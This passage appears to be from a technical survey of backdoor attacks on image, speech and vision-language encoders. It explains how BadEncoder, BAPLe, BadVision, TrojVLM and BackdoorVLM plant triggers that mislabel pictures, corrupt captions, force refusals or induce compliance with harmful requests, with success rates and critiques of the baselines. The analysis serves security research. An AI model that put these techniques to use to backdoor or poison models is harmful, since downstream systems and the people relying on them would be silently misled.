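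Jin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 99% with mismatched pairs making up 0.05% of the data, and say MedCLIP stayed accurate on ordinary X-rays. Their triggers included a white or black square covering about 2% of the image. Real X-rays often contain similar marks, so a radiologist might not find one suspicious.

The two test tasks have only two labels each: Covid or no Covid, and pneumonia or no pneumonia. The pneumonia set has 200 images per label, so the expected baseline is about 50% unless the test excludes images that belong to the target class.

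*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) does leave those images out. It tests an earlier attack called BAPLe, which keeps both encoders frozen and trains a malicious prompt together with a faint noise trigger. The attack also adds a small patch to the image. The tests cover MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three chest X-ray datasets, and the tissue-image models PLIP and QuiltNet on three tissue datasets.

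The attack's success rate was at least 95.5% in ten of the twelve combinations, and 90.5% and 82.0% in the other two, both on QuiltNet. For MedCLIP on the Covid dataset, it was 99.6%. A clean prompt is 82.2% accurate on that dataset, so the baseline could be at most about 18% if the classes are balanced and the trigger has no effect on the clean system. Accuracy on images without the trigger usually stayed within a few points of the clean prompt's. The large exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, a set of hospital X-rays, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A builder who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice that drop.

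Ordinary patch triggers gave much less consistent results. A standard patch attack reached 94.2% to 100% on BioMedCLIP but only 28.4% to 51.0% on MedCLIP. Because the image and text encoders are frozen, the prompt can exploit only the image encoder's existing responses to the trigger, and the two models' image encoders probably differ in how strongly they respond to a given patch. BAPLe gets around this by adjusting the noise as well as the prompt.

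This may also explain why a malicious prompt and its trigger sometimes work on an encoder they weren't designed for. When Khan and colleagues moved them from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the success rate was less than 10 percentage points below that of an attack made for BioMedCLIP. The attack weakened considerably when moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Hospitals that share prompts could therefore be vulnerable to the same attack even if they use different models, though this would depend on the models and the task.

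Khan and colleagues also trained replacement prompts on clean images, keeping them away from the malicious prompts. The triggers still succeeded between 5.1% and 66.6% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. So the choice of prompt matters a lot, but replacing the prompt doesn't always remove the effect. The noise was tailored to the image encoder as well as the prompt, so it probably keeps some influence when the prompt changes, as an adversarial example would.

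### Larger and newer encoders

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small encoders of an older design. Even Xiang and colleagues' 2026 audit used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021. The largest model in these studies is a huge version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. Bai and colleagues' attack on it succeeded 99.90% of the time on a dataset of human actions, while clean accuracy rose from 80.56% to 84.49%. The attack leaves the encoders unchanged, so this result shows that a very large model can follow a malicious prompt, but not how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor in its weights.

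None of these experiments used SigLIP, a newer family of image-text encoders from Google. SigLIP learns to predict whether each picture and text belong together, one pair at a time, while CLIP learns to pick the matching caption from a batch. Zero-shot classification works the same way with both, so a trigger that moves a picture's embedding should make a SigLIP classifier mislabel the picture too. The CLIP results don't show whether SigLIP would learn a trigger from poisoned captions as readily as CLIP does.

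## Feature extraction: classifiers trained on a compromised encoder's output

Zero-shot CLIP classifies only about 30% of traffic signs correctly. A builder with labelled photographs of signs can do much better by computing each photograph's embedding with the same encoder and training a small classifier to predict the label from it. When Jia and colleagues did this, accuracy rose to 82.36%. The encoder stays frozen, so training changes only the weights of the classifier, which had two hidden layers in their tests.

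Write *f′* for the backdoored encoder, as before, and *g* for the classifier. Given photographs *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, the builder looks for

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i} \ell\big(g(f'(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. Every photograph and label can be correct, and no outsider needs access to the training. The finished system labels a picture *x* by computing *g\*(f′(x))*.

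### Why clean training data does not remove the backdoor

The backdoored encoder gives ordinary pictures almost the same embeddings as the clean encoder, so training on either encoder's output produces almost the same classifier. The training data contain no triggered pictures, so training never penalises the classifier for mislabelling one. When the classifier later receives a triggered picture, it assigns the label that fits the picture's embedding.

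As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, with dogs near (0.9, 0.2) and trucks near (0.2, 0.9). The classifier learns to label an image "truck" when the second entry is larger. A photo of a dog with the trigger has the embedding (0.25, 0.88), so the classifier labels it "truck". A classifier that labelled that point "dog" would also mislabel real trucks, because their embeddings are close to it. Training on more labelled photos of dogs and trucks would only strengthen the link between that region and "truck". The classifiers' training sets in these experiments ranged from 5,000 images of everyday objects to 73,257 images of house numbers, and the attack worked with all of them.

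Even training the classifier on triggered pictures with correct labels might not help much. If pictures of dogs, ships and horses all get nearly the same embedding once they carry the trigger, a classifier that receives only the embedding cannot tell them apart. Very low accuracy on these pictures would reveal the problem, but a builder would have to know the trigger to make them.

### Results on small encoders, Google's encoder and CLIP

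Jia and colleagues tested BadEncoder on four encoders, with three tasks for each. The target classes were "airplane" for CIFAR-10, "truck" for STL-10, "priority sign" for the traffic-sign dataset and "one" for the house-number dataset.

| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Baseline rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
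| | House numbers | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| | STL-10 | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| Small, pre-trained on STL-10 | Traffic signs | 76.12% | 76.63% | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| | House numbers | 55.35% | 65.59% | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 86.77% | 86.55% | 12.30% | 98.51% |
| Google's, pre-trained on ImageNet | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| | House numbers | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
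| | STL-10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| | House numbers | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| | STL-10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |

The traffic sign results are the most convincing here. The baseline attack success rates are at most 5.47%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the success. These classifiers are also accurate enough that someone might use them, unlike the zero-shot sign classifier.

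Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in eight of the twelve cases and rose by more than that in the other four. The largest loss was 0.40 points. On house numbers, the small encoders gained more than ten points, which Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute to the extra training that planted the backdoor. Many of the house-number pictures contain distracting digits at the sides, and the extra training may have produced features that are less affected by them. The gain grew with the number of images used in the attack, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would use a clean encoder with the same amount of extra training. Whatever the cause, a builder who tested on house numbers would have preferred the backdoored encoder to the original.

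The trigger was an easily visible square that covered about a tenth of the image for the small encoders and about a twentieth for the two larger ones. Smaller squares also worked in some tasks, but the smallest size that gave a high success rate depended on the task and on the encoder's pre-training data.

In another test, Jia and colleagues planted three backdoors in one small encoder, each with its own coloured square and its own task. The success rates were 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on both house numbers and STL-10, and accuracy on images without a trigger was about as high as in the single-backdoor attacks. They also planted three backdoors for the same task, each with a different target label, and each trigger produced its label at least 99.73% of the time. The attacker chose the tasks and labels in advance in both experiments, so the results show that one encoder can hold several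 backdoors but do not show that a single trigger works across tasks.

### When the classifier mislabels the reference image

BadEncoder's success rate fell to 11.64% and 0.23% with the two reference images that the victim's classifier did not recognise as trucks. The attacker has no sure way to prevent this, because the victim trains the classifier after the encoder is released. Two victims with the same task could also train classifiers that disagree about the same reference image.

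Using several reference images reduces the risk. Jia and colleagues conclude from the 99.24% success rate with all three truck images that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one of them. That conclusion rests on a single combination, which included the one image already known to work.

For the victim, a failed attack of this kind may be little better than a successful one. If the classifier takes the reference truck for a car, it will label nearly every triggered picture "car". With ten equally common classes, its accuracy on those pictures will fall from about 76% to about 10%. The rate of 11.64% is harder to interpret than the one near zero, because it is close to the baseline of 10.38%, as it would be if the trigger did nothing, but is also compatible with the trigger ruining most of the answers. Accuracy on triggered pictures would distinguish between these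 cases, but accuracy on ordinary pictures, which stayed at 76.10% and 75.63% in the two failed attacks, cannot.

### Tasks the attacker did not foresee

The same reasoning applies to a victim whose task has no truck label at all. Suppose a builder uses the encoder to sort flowers, and a photo of a rose carries the trigger. The encoder still gives it an embedding close to that of a truck, and the classifier still has to answer with a flower. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, gives each flower *k* a score and picks the highest:

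$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k}\,\big(w_k \cdot v^{*} + b_k\big)$$

Here *v\** is the truck-like embedding, and the victim's classifier learns the weights *w_k* and the constants *b_k* during training. All triggered pictures land near *v\**, so they will probably all get the same label, whatever flower they show. That label depends on the victim's data and perhaps on chance, because the training set has no examples near *v\** to determine it.

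An attacker who wants roses classified as tulips therefore gains little from a backdoor whose target is "truck", but one who only wants the system to fail may gain a lot. If the classifier has only two labels, such as "defect" and "no defect", the label it happens to give triggered images could also be the more harmful one.

This is inferred from how the attack works, and there is little direct evidence for it. Jia and colleagues tested tasks that an attack had not targeted and found little change in accuracy. An encoder attacked for traffic signs scored 75.94% on STL-10, compared with 76.14% before the attack. But that comparison used images without the trigger, so it doesn't show what the trigger does in such a task. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) also studies attackers who can anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class, and it makes no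 claim about unrelated tasks. Its tests include DINOv2, a widely used image encoder from Meta trained without captions, but cover only classification.

In *Backdoor Attacks to Pre-trained Unified Foundation Models*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues sought an attack that works across tasks and across both images and text. Their proof of concept used one small model that handles both, with one image classification task and one text classification task, and a target label picked from each task's own list. The trigger succeeded on 85.13% or 96.34% of images, depending on its form, and on 100% of texts, where the baseline was already 50.91%. The attacker had foreseen both tasks, so these results do not test the attack on an unforeseen one.

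### Backdoors that need no target

An attacker who doesn't know the task can try to make every answer wrong instead of choosing a particular one. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) did this with a backdoor in BERT, a language model that builders adapted to many tasks, by teaching it to predict random words whenever a trigger word appeared. Across ten tasks, the trigger word lowered performance by roughly 20% to 100% relative to a clean model on the same text. In sentiment classification, accuracy fell from 92.20% to 51.26%, about what guessing between two labels would give, while question answering lost only about a fifth to a quarter of its score. The victims in this study retrained the whole model for each task instead of freezing it.

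The clearest evidence from encoders used mainly for their features comes from speech. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked HuBERT and WavLM, two encoders that turn recordings into lists of numbers for other systems to use. They used everyday sounds as triggers, such as a siren or a barking dog, and mixed them into the recording at a random moment.

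The attack pushes the representation of any triggered recording towards one fixed list of numbers unrelated to the recording. If every triggered recording had exactly this representation, a system built on it would give them all the same answer, whether it was recognising words or speakers. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the system's task. In practice the push is incomplete, so some information about the recording can survive.

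Yun and colleagues tested eight tasks from SUPERB, a standard set of speech tasks, and a separate transcription task. Builders usually retrain the whole encoder for transcription but not for the other tasks. The table gives the results for HuBERT with the siren.

| Task | Measure | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | word errors (%) | 14.4 | 11.4 | 98.4 |
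| Recognising speech sounds | sound errors (%) | 8.2 | 5.4 | 99.8 |
| Spotting keywords | accuracy (%) | 93.3 | 94.3 | 28.0 |
| Classifying a command's intent | accuracy (%) | 95.5 | 98.2 | 6.6 |
| Recognising emotion | accuracy (%) | 61.2 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Identifying the speaker | accuracy (%) | 79.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| Verifying a speaker | equal error rate (%) | 6.1 | 5.5 | 31.3 |
| Working out who speaks when | error rate (%) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 25.3 |
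| Translating English speech into German | BLEU score (higher is better) | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

(The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing gives 50%.)

Performance got much worse on all nine tasks, and the column for the clean encoder shows that the siren alone did not cause the drop. With the siren, transcription and speaker identification were useless, but emotion recognition stayed somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and speaker verification was still clearly better than chance. On ordinary recordings, the backdoored encoder did about as well as the clean one on most tasks. The exception was speaker identification, where accuracy fell from 81.9% to 76.9%, a drop that a careful builder might notice.

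The attack's effect also depended on which of the encoder's layers a system used. Some speech systems use only the last layer, while others use a weighted mix of all of them. Yun and colleagues tried a version of the attack that altered only the last layer's output. With the siren, transcription still failed, with a word error rate of 96.2%, but emotion recognition was unharmed at 63.1% accuracy and speaker identification still reached 74.3%. Presumably, systems that mix the layers could still use features from the earlier ones. Even an untargeted backdoor can therefore spare some tasks if it doesn't alter the features they depend on.

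The trigger still worked when played aloud. With the speech coming from one loudspeaker and the siren from another, each a metre from the microphone, the backdoored system got 82.74% of words wrong, compared with 24.84% for the clean one. Attacks on WavLM gave similar results to those on HuBERT.

These experiments make it plausible that an untargeted backdoor in an image encoder would also harm many tasks, including ones the attacker never considered. They don't establish how much harm it would do, since image systems use different features in different ways.

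### Detection, segmentation and depth

Some systems work out where things are in a picture. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to it, and a depth model estimates how far away each point is. These systems typically use the encoder's grid of features, which has separate numbers for each region. Banerjee et al. (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, describe a detector that looks for dividing cells in tissue images. They used six frozen encoders, four of them based on DINOv2, and discarded the summary of the whole picture. A backdoor that changed only the summary would have no effect on such a detector.

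Research on backdoors in vision has focused on classification. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats segmentation as a separate problem because a segmentation model labels every pixel and depends on the surrounding context. It reports that an early attack on segmentation had low success rates.

In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether a backdoor passes from a pre-trained model to a detector. They planted backdoors during pre-training, froze the pre-trained part and trained a detector on top of it with clean images. They counted the attack as a success if the detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it a banana.

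| Pre-training | Backdoor | Success in classification | Success in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Plain patch | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Labelled images | Pattern blended over the picture | 99.99% | 9.37% |
| Labelled images | Slight warping of the picture | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| Labelled images | Designed for detection | 100.00% | 88.20% |
| Unlabelled images | BadEncoder | 73.71% | 0.40% |
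| Unlabelled images | Designed for detection | 98.38% | 37.60% |

Backdoors that succeeded almost every time in classification almost always failed in detection, as did BadEncoder. Liu and colleagues explain that these attacks link the target to the combination of the trigger and the surrounding image. This works for a classifier, which uses the whole image, but a detector classifies the trigger's region largely on its own. Their own attack links the target to the trigger alone and gives the trigger the texture of the target object. When pre-training used labels, the attack succeeded 86.64% to 99.60% of the time in detection and segmentation on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, depending on the target.

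Both the low and the high figures need some caution. The low ones count only false bananas, so they would miss any cases where a trigger makes the detector overlook a real object or mislabel it. The high ones lack a baseline, because Liu and colleagues give no success rate for a clean model in these comparisons. A patch with the texture of a banana might occasionally lead even a clean detector to report a banana, so the backdoor may not account for all of the 88.20%.

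There is even less evidence for the encoders that builders now favour for this kind of work. The detectors in that comparison used ResNet-50, an older design, and *Poison-then-Hide* tested DINOv2 only on classification. None of these studies tested depth estimation, where the output is a distance and a target such as "banana" has no obvious meaning. An untargeted backdoor that corrupted the whole grid of features could distort the distances, but a backdoor like BadEncoder, which controls only the summary, might leave them nearly intact.

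## Image captioning and visual question answering

A system that captions photographs or answers questions about them usually joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into the grid of features described earlier. A small network called a connector converts this grid into embeddings like those the language model receives for words. The language model then processes these embeddings together with the user's request and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

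Write *f(x)* for the grid that the encoder produces from image *x*, *C* for the connector and *q* for the user's request. The probability of a reply with tokens *y₁* to *y_T* is

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, C(f(x)),\, q\big)$$

The picture appears in this formula only through *f(x)*, so the language model has no other information about it. If a trigger makes the encoder produce the grid for a picture of a cat on a carpet, the language model will probably describe a cat on a carpet.

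Many developers use a ready-made encoder. Among open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP's image encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, a large encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Both models' developers kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so a backdoor in it would have stayed in the finished model.

### Why a caption is harder to control than a label

To make a classifier output "truck", an attacker only has to move the image's embedding far enough for "truck" to score higher than the other labels. A caption isn't chosen from a fixed list, and it can mention objects, colours, positions and surroundings. The language model will describe the target convincingly only if the features for all of these resemble the target's.

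A partial change in an image's features may have little effect on its caption. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, faint noise moved a photograph's features some way towards those of a target image. LLaVA-1.5 had described the original photograph as a white and purple bus at a bus stop. With the noise, it still described a bus but got some details wrong, saying it was white and pink and driving down a street.

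To deceive a user convincingly, a backdoored model must also answer follow-up questions in a way that fits the false image. Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a photograph of vehicles stopped at a red light and a backdoor whose target was a clear, tree-lined road. When they asked whether it was safe to keep driving at the same speed, the model answered yes and described the trees. It also approved an immediate left turn. The attacker doesn't have to prepare these answers, because the language model generates them from the encoder's false representation of the photograph. This is a single example, not a test of a driving system.

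### BadVision: a backdoor in the encoder alone

BadVision, the attack by Liu and Zhang, uses a fixed pattern of noise over the whole picture as its trigger. The noise changes each colour value by at most about 3% of its range, which is too faint for people to notice. Liu and Zhang first adjusted the noise so that the clean encoder's features for triggered pictures moved towards those of the target image. Then they altered the encoder's weights to bring these features much closer to the target's while keeping the features of ordinary pictures nearly the same. Part of the training was also meant to hide the backdoor from detection. The attacker needs the encoder and some ordinary images, but not the connector or the language model.

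BadVision was tested on 10,000 images from five datasets. An attack counted as successful when the caption contained the target's main concept, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The comparisons were BadEncoder and noise applied to the unaltered encoder. The ranges below cover the five datasets.

| Encoder and model | Attack | Similarity of triggered images to the target | Similarity of clean images to their original features | Captions naming the target |
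|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, in LLaVA-1.5 | None | 0.28–0.30 | – | not reported |
| | Noise, unaltered encoder | 0.52–0.63 | – | 10–53% |
| | BadEncoder | 0.58–0.59 | 0.54–0.56 | 0–4% |
| | BadVision | 0.85–0.86 | 0.95 | 100% |
| EVA, in MiniGPT-4 | None | 0.49–0.51 | – | not reported |
| | Noise, unaltered encoder | 0.53–0.55 | – | 0–3% |
| | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.85–0.88 | 99–100% |
| | BadVision | 0.76–0.77 | 0.85–0.88 | 98–99% |

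BadVision succeeded at least 98% of the time on both encoders. As a rough baseline, noise on the unaltered encoder produced the target in 25% of captions from LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and 2% from MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA, averaged over the datasets. The backdoor therefore accounts for about three quarters of the success on CLIP and nearly all of it on EVA. The baseline is rough because Liu and Zhang adapted the noise from an existing adversarial attack instead of testing BadVision's own trigger on a clean encoder.

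The similarity values are not comparable between encoders, because ordinary pictures have a similarity of about 0.50 to the target in EVA, compared with 0.29 in CLIP. There is no single similarity at which a caption switches to the target.

Liu and Zhang also tested the CLIP backdoor in the version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model has 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Without further backdoor training, the attack succeeded on 100% of 2,000 triggered COCO images, and the target never appeared in the captions of images without the trigger. The attack therefore doesn't depend on one particular language model. But the two models belong to the same family and use the same encoder, so the result is weaker evidence about a system from another developer with a different kind of connector.

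Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online, and that these changes may destroy the faint noise used as the trigger and prevent the backdoor from activating. Their success rates apply to images that reach the encoder with the trigger intact.

### How far performance falls

Researchers often use CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) to measure how well captions describe the actual picture, since counting the captions that name the target doesn't show this. CIDEr compares a caption with several captions written by people. It counts the phrases of one to four words that they share and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. If people wrote "a dog catches a frisbee in the park", a caption gains far more from sharing "catches a frisbee" than from sharing "in the".

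For a caption *c* and *m* human captions *s₁* to *s_m*, the basic form of the score is

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{K}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\, g_n(s_j)\big)$$

where *g_n* lists the weighted counts of phrases with *n* words and *K* is a scaling constant. Published scores can exceed 100, so they are not percentages. A score near zero means that the caption shares almost no informative phrases with the human ones.

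Liu and Zhang evaluated captioning on COCO, Flickr30k and VizWiz, and visual question answering on GQA, VQAv2 and three versions of POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the picture. The table gives CIDEr for the captioning datasets, accuracy in per cent for GQA and VQAv2, and the F1 score for POPE.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, clean encoder | LLaVA-1.5, BadVision, no trigger | LLaVA-1.5, BadVision, trigger | MiniGPT-4, clean encoder | MiniGPT-4, BadVision, no trigger | MiniGPT-4, BadVision, trigger |
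|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
| GQA | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| POPE, three versions | 83.7–86.9 | 83.6–86.8 | 1.2 | 73.3–83.0 | 72.1–82.9 | 59.6–61.6 |

Without the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 lost 3.9 to 4.7 points in captioning and at most 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, which a builder would probably not notice. With the trigger, both models produced captions that had almost nothing in common with the human-written ones.

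Question-answering accuracy fell less, partly because a model can get some answers right without the picture. More than a third of the questions for LLaVA-1.5 had only two possible answers. With triggered pictures, its accuracy was 54% on those questions, which is close to guessing, and 14.73% on open-ended ones. MiniGPT-4 answered barely a quarter of the VQAv2 questions correctly even with a clean encoder, so its small loss on that benchmark is weak evidence that the model resists the attack.

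The F1 score on POPE combines how often the model's yes answers are right with how many of the true yes answers it finds. In a balanced test, a model that always answers no gets zero, even though half its answers are right. LLaVA-1.5's score of 1.2 therefore suggests that it answered no to nearly everything. A model that always answers yes gets about 67, so MiniGPT-4's scores of around 60 on triggered pictures are no better than a model could get by ignoring the picture.

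Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6% for LLaVA-1.5 over the eight benchmarks. A simple average of the relative falls in their published scores gives about 86% for LLaVA-1.5 and 45% for MiniGPT-4, so they must have averaged differently to get 77.6%. Captioning almost completely failed in both models, which is the clearest result, but an average over such different measures hides it.

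One baseline result is hard to explain. With noise on the unaltered CLIP encoder, 53% of the VizWiz captions reportedly named the target, yet the CIDEr score on VizWiz fell only from 83.2 to 81.0. If half the captions had described the target instead of the picture, the score should have fallen much further. The two tests may have used different targets, or the captions may have mentioned the target alongside a correct description. BadVision's results don't have this problem, because its high success rates come with very low caption scores.

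### Making the captions useless instead of choosing them

Liu and Zhang also built LLaVA-1.5 on an encoder with the untargeted version of their backdoor. Without the trigger, the model's CIDEr score on COCO was 95.6, slightly above the 91.2 for the clean encoder. With the trigger, the score fell to 2.4, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 77.6% to 0.5%. Scores on the other three benchmarks they tested were between 0.3 and 1.3 with the trigger.

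An accuracy of 0.5% is far below what a model could get by guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers to most questions. This fits the example captions, some of which describe an unrelated scene while others are fragments such as "The image." or "A poster for this image." A user would notice these fragments much more easily than a fluent description of the wrong picture, but that may not matter to an attacker who only wants a system to fail.

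The experiment doesn't show how much of this damage comes from the altered weights. Liu and Zhang adjusted the noise to disrupt the clean encoder before altering the encoder, but for the untargeted attack they don't report how the clean encoder performs with the same noise. Noise aimed at a target did little harm to benchmark scores, but noise designed only to disrupt features could do more.

### Do older attacks reach captions?

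On EVA, BadEncoder worked as well as BadVision, with the target in 99% or more of the captions. On CLIP, the target appeared in only about 2% of captions on average, and the attack damaged the encoder's captioning so badly that any builder would have noticed. Even without the trigger, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 had a CIDEr score of 3.5 on COCO, compared with 91.2 for the clean model. The backdoored model described a photograph of a parked aeroplane as a dark-coloured dog in a room.

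The similarity table shows the same damage. In CLIP, the features of clean images had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the original features, compared with at least 0.845 in EVA. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, the smaller encoder, lacked the capacity to learn this backdoor and still do its ordinary task well. BadEncoder had worked very well on CLIP in Jia and colleagues' classification tests, with little loss of accuracy. But those tests used a different version of CLIP and only its pooled embedding, so they didn't measure damage to the detailed grid.

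Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) also got mixed results with BadEncoder. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, they adapted it to three models and counted how often a fixed phrase appeared in the output. The phrase appeared in all of MiniGPT-4's triggered outputs and 99.6% of InstructBLIP's, but in none of BLIP-2's. BLIP-2's CIDEr score on ordinary Flickr8k pictures also fell to 0.0. A reference picture alone is unlikely to produce an exact phrase, so their version presumably differed a good deal from the original attack. BadEncoder can affect captions in some models, but a high success rate in classification doesn't guarantee that it will.

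The evidence on data poisoning is weaker still. Liu and Zhang tested two poisoning attacks, which raised similarity to one chosen target image by at most about 0.03, but the test didn't involve captions. A backdoor trained on basketball captions might give triggered pictures features that the language model describes as basketball, without making them resemble any particular photograph of it. The test also used two CLIP encoders smaller than the one in LLaVA-1.5. The results therefore don't show how often a caption would name the target class.

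### Backdoors in the connector or the language model

An attacker who can alter the connector can control the text more directly. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked BLIP-2, whose connector condenses the picture into 32 embeddings for the language model. They trained only the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. When a small patch appeared in the picture, the model inserted a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise normal reply.

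In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the inserted text appeared in 97.5% to 99.7% of BLIP-2's outputs on triggered pictures. The rest of the output stayed accurate. On Flickr8k, with the inserted text removed, the backdoored model's CIDEr scores on triggered pictures were 114.3 to 116.5, compared with 113.5 for the clean model. BadVision instead produces a fluent reply about the wrong picture, so a reader who can see the picture could notice the error but would find no suspicious phrase in the text.

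Lyu and colleagues also ran a test in which they kept only the 1% of image features that contained the patch and set the rest to zero. The inserted text still appeared at a high rate, so the connector had evidently linked the text to the patch itself, largely regardless of the rest of the picture.

VLOOD, a later attack by Lyu, Yao and colleagues, doesn't require the data used to fine-tune the victim's model. They used 3,000 image-text pairs from a different dataset and made a poisoned copy of each. The phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" appeared in at least 99.7% of triggered captions from BLIP-2 and in about 98% of triggered outputs in question answering. Triggered captions on COCO still described the picture, but their quality score was 122.1, compared with 134.7 for the clean model.

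A backdoor trigger can be a concept shown in the image, rather than a patch or added noise. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that concept triggers can be as effective on BLIP-2 as explicit image triggers. An ordinary, unaltered photograph that shows the concept could therefore activate the backdoor.

A backdoor in the connector depends on how the connector interacts with its language model. Builders inherit the backdoor if they download the complete model, but not if they take only the clean encoder. Replacing the complete model's encoder with the publisher's copy doesn't remove the backdoor, because the encoder's weights were never changed.

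Liu and Zhang compared BadVision with ImgTrojan, an attack that poisons the examples used to train the connector and language model. They had to train ImgTrojan separately for each size of LLaVA-1.5. It succeeded 86.3% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 65.7% on the larger one. A backdoor in a shared encoder could affect far more systems because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the work for each language model.

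### What an altered encoder can make a language model write

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoors in vision-language models, gives evidence against a division that the results so far might suggest, in which encoders control what the model sees and the other parts control what it writes. Its experiments put the same kind of backdoor into different parts of LLaVA-1.5. The trigger was a patch of random noise, and the poisoned examples amounted to about 5% of the clean training data.

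The benchmark covers five kinds of malicious output: refusing every request, adding a fixed phrase to the answer, complying with a harmful request, naming the wrong object (such as calling a car a banana), and responding as if every picture were the same image (such as the *Mona Lisa*). The table shows how often each occurred when the trigger was present.

| Part trained on the poisoned data | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Car becomes banana | *Mona Lisa* |
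|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Connector and language model | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Training only the encoder, with the language model's weights unchanged, was enough to make the model refuse requests or add an exact phrase. The encoder must have learned to produce features that act on the language model somewhat like an instruction. When only the encoder was trained, the hardest task was replacing one concept with another while keeping the rest of the answer.

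The 97.1% figure for harmful requests overstates the backdoor's effect. The benchmark counts a reply as compliant if it begins with "Sure, here is", and the original LLaVA-1.5 already did this for 35.6% of harmful requests without a trigger. The opening words also don't show whether the rest of the reply was harmful.

These encoder attacks required much more knowledge than BadVision. The training adjusted the encoder according to the text that LLaVA-1.5 produced, so the attacker needed access to the rest of the model. Features that lead one language model to refuse might not have that effect on another. The experiment didn't test the altered encoder in a different model, so it doesn't show whether the encoder could control the text of many systems in this way.

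The BackdoorVLM benchmark also repeated the BadVision attack, with the *Mona Lisa* as the target, and obtained a success rate of only 52.7%. The model's scores on ordinary pictures stayed close to the original's. The lower rate may be partly due to the trigger, since BackdoorVLM reports using one image trigger for all the methods in this comparison, while BadVision was designed around noise tailored to the encoder. The questions also differed. Liu and Zhang asked for a caption, which naturally names the main subject, whereas BackdoorVLM asked varied questions about the original pictures, and an answer could be based entirely on the *Mona Lisa* without naming it. The result still suggests that the near-perfect rates may not hold under other conditions.

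### Newer vision-language models

Some simple image triggers work less well on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, than on LLaVA-1.5. BackdoorVLM tested both models with about 1% of the training data poisoned and their encoders frozen. A picture blended faintly over the whole image made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 97.3% of requests and Qwen2.5-VL refuse 64.3%. When the attack aimed to add a phrase to the response instead, the same trigger succeeded 93.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. A small noise patch almost never caused a refusal or added the phrase in either model.

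Text triggers were much more reliable. A trigger word in the user's request produced a refusal at least 99.9% of the time in both models. When the training examples contained triggers in both the picture and the text, the text trigger alone usually worked almost as well as the pair, while the image trigger alone rarely worked. The success rate of a combined trigger can therefore be very weak evidence about the image encoder.

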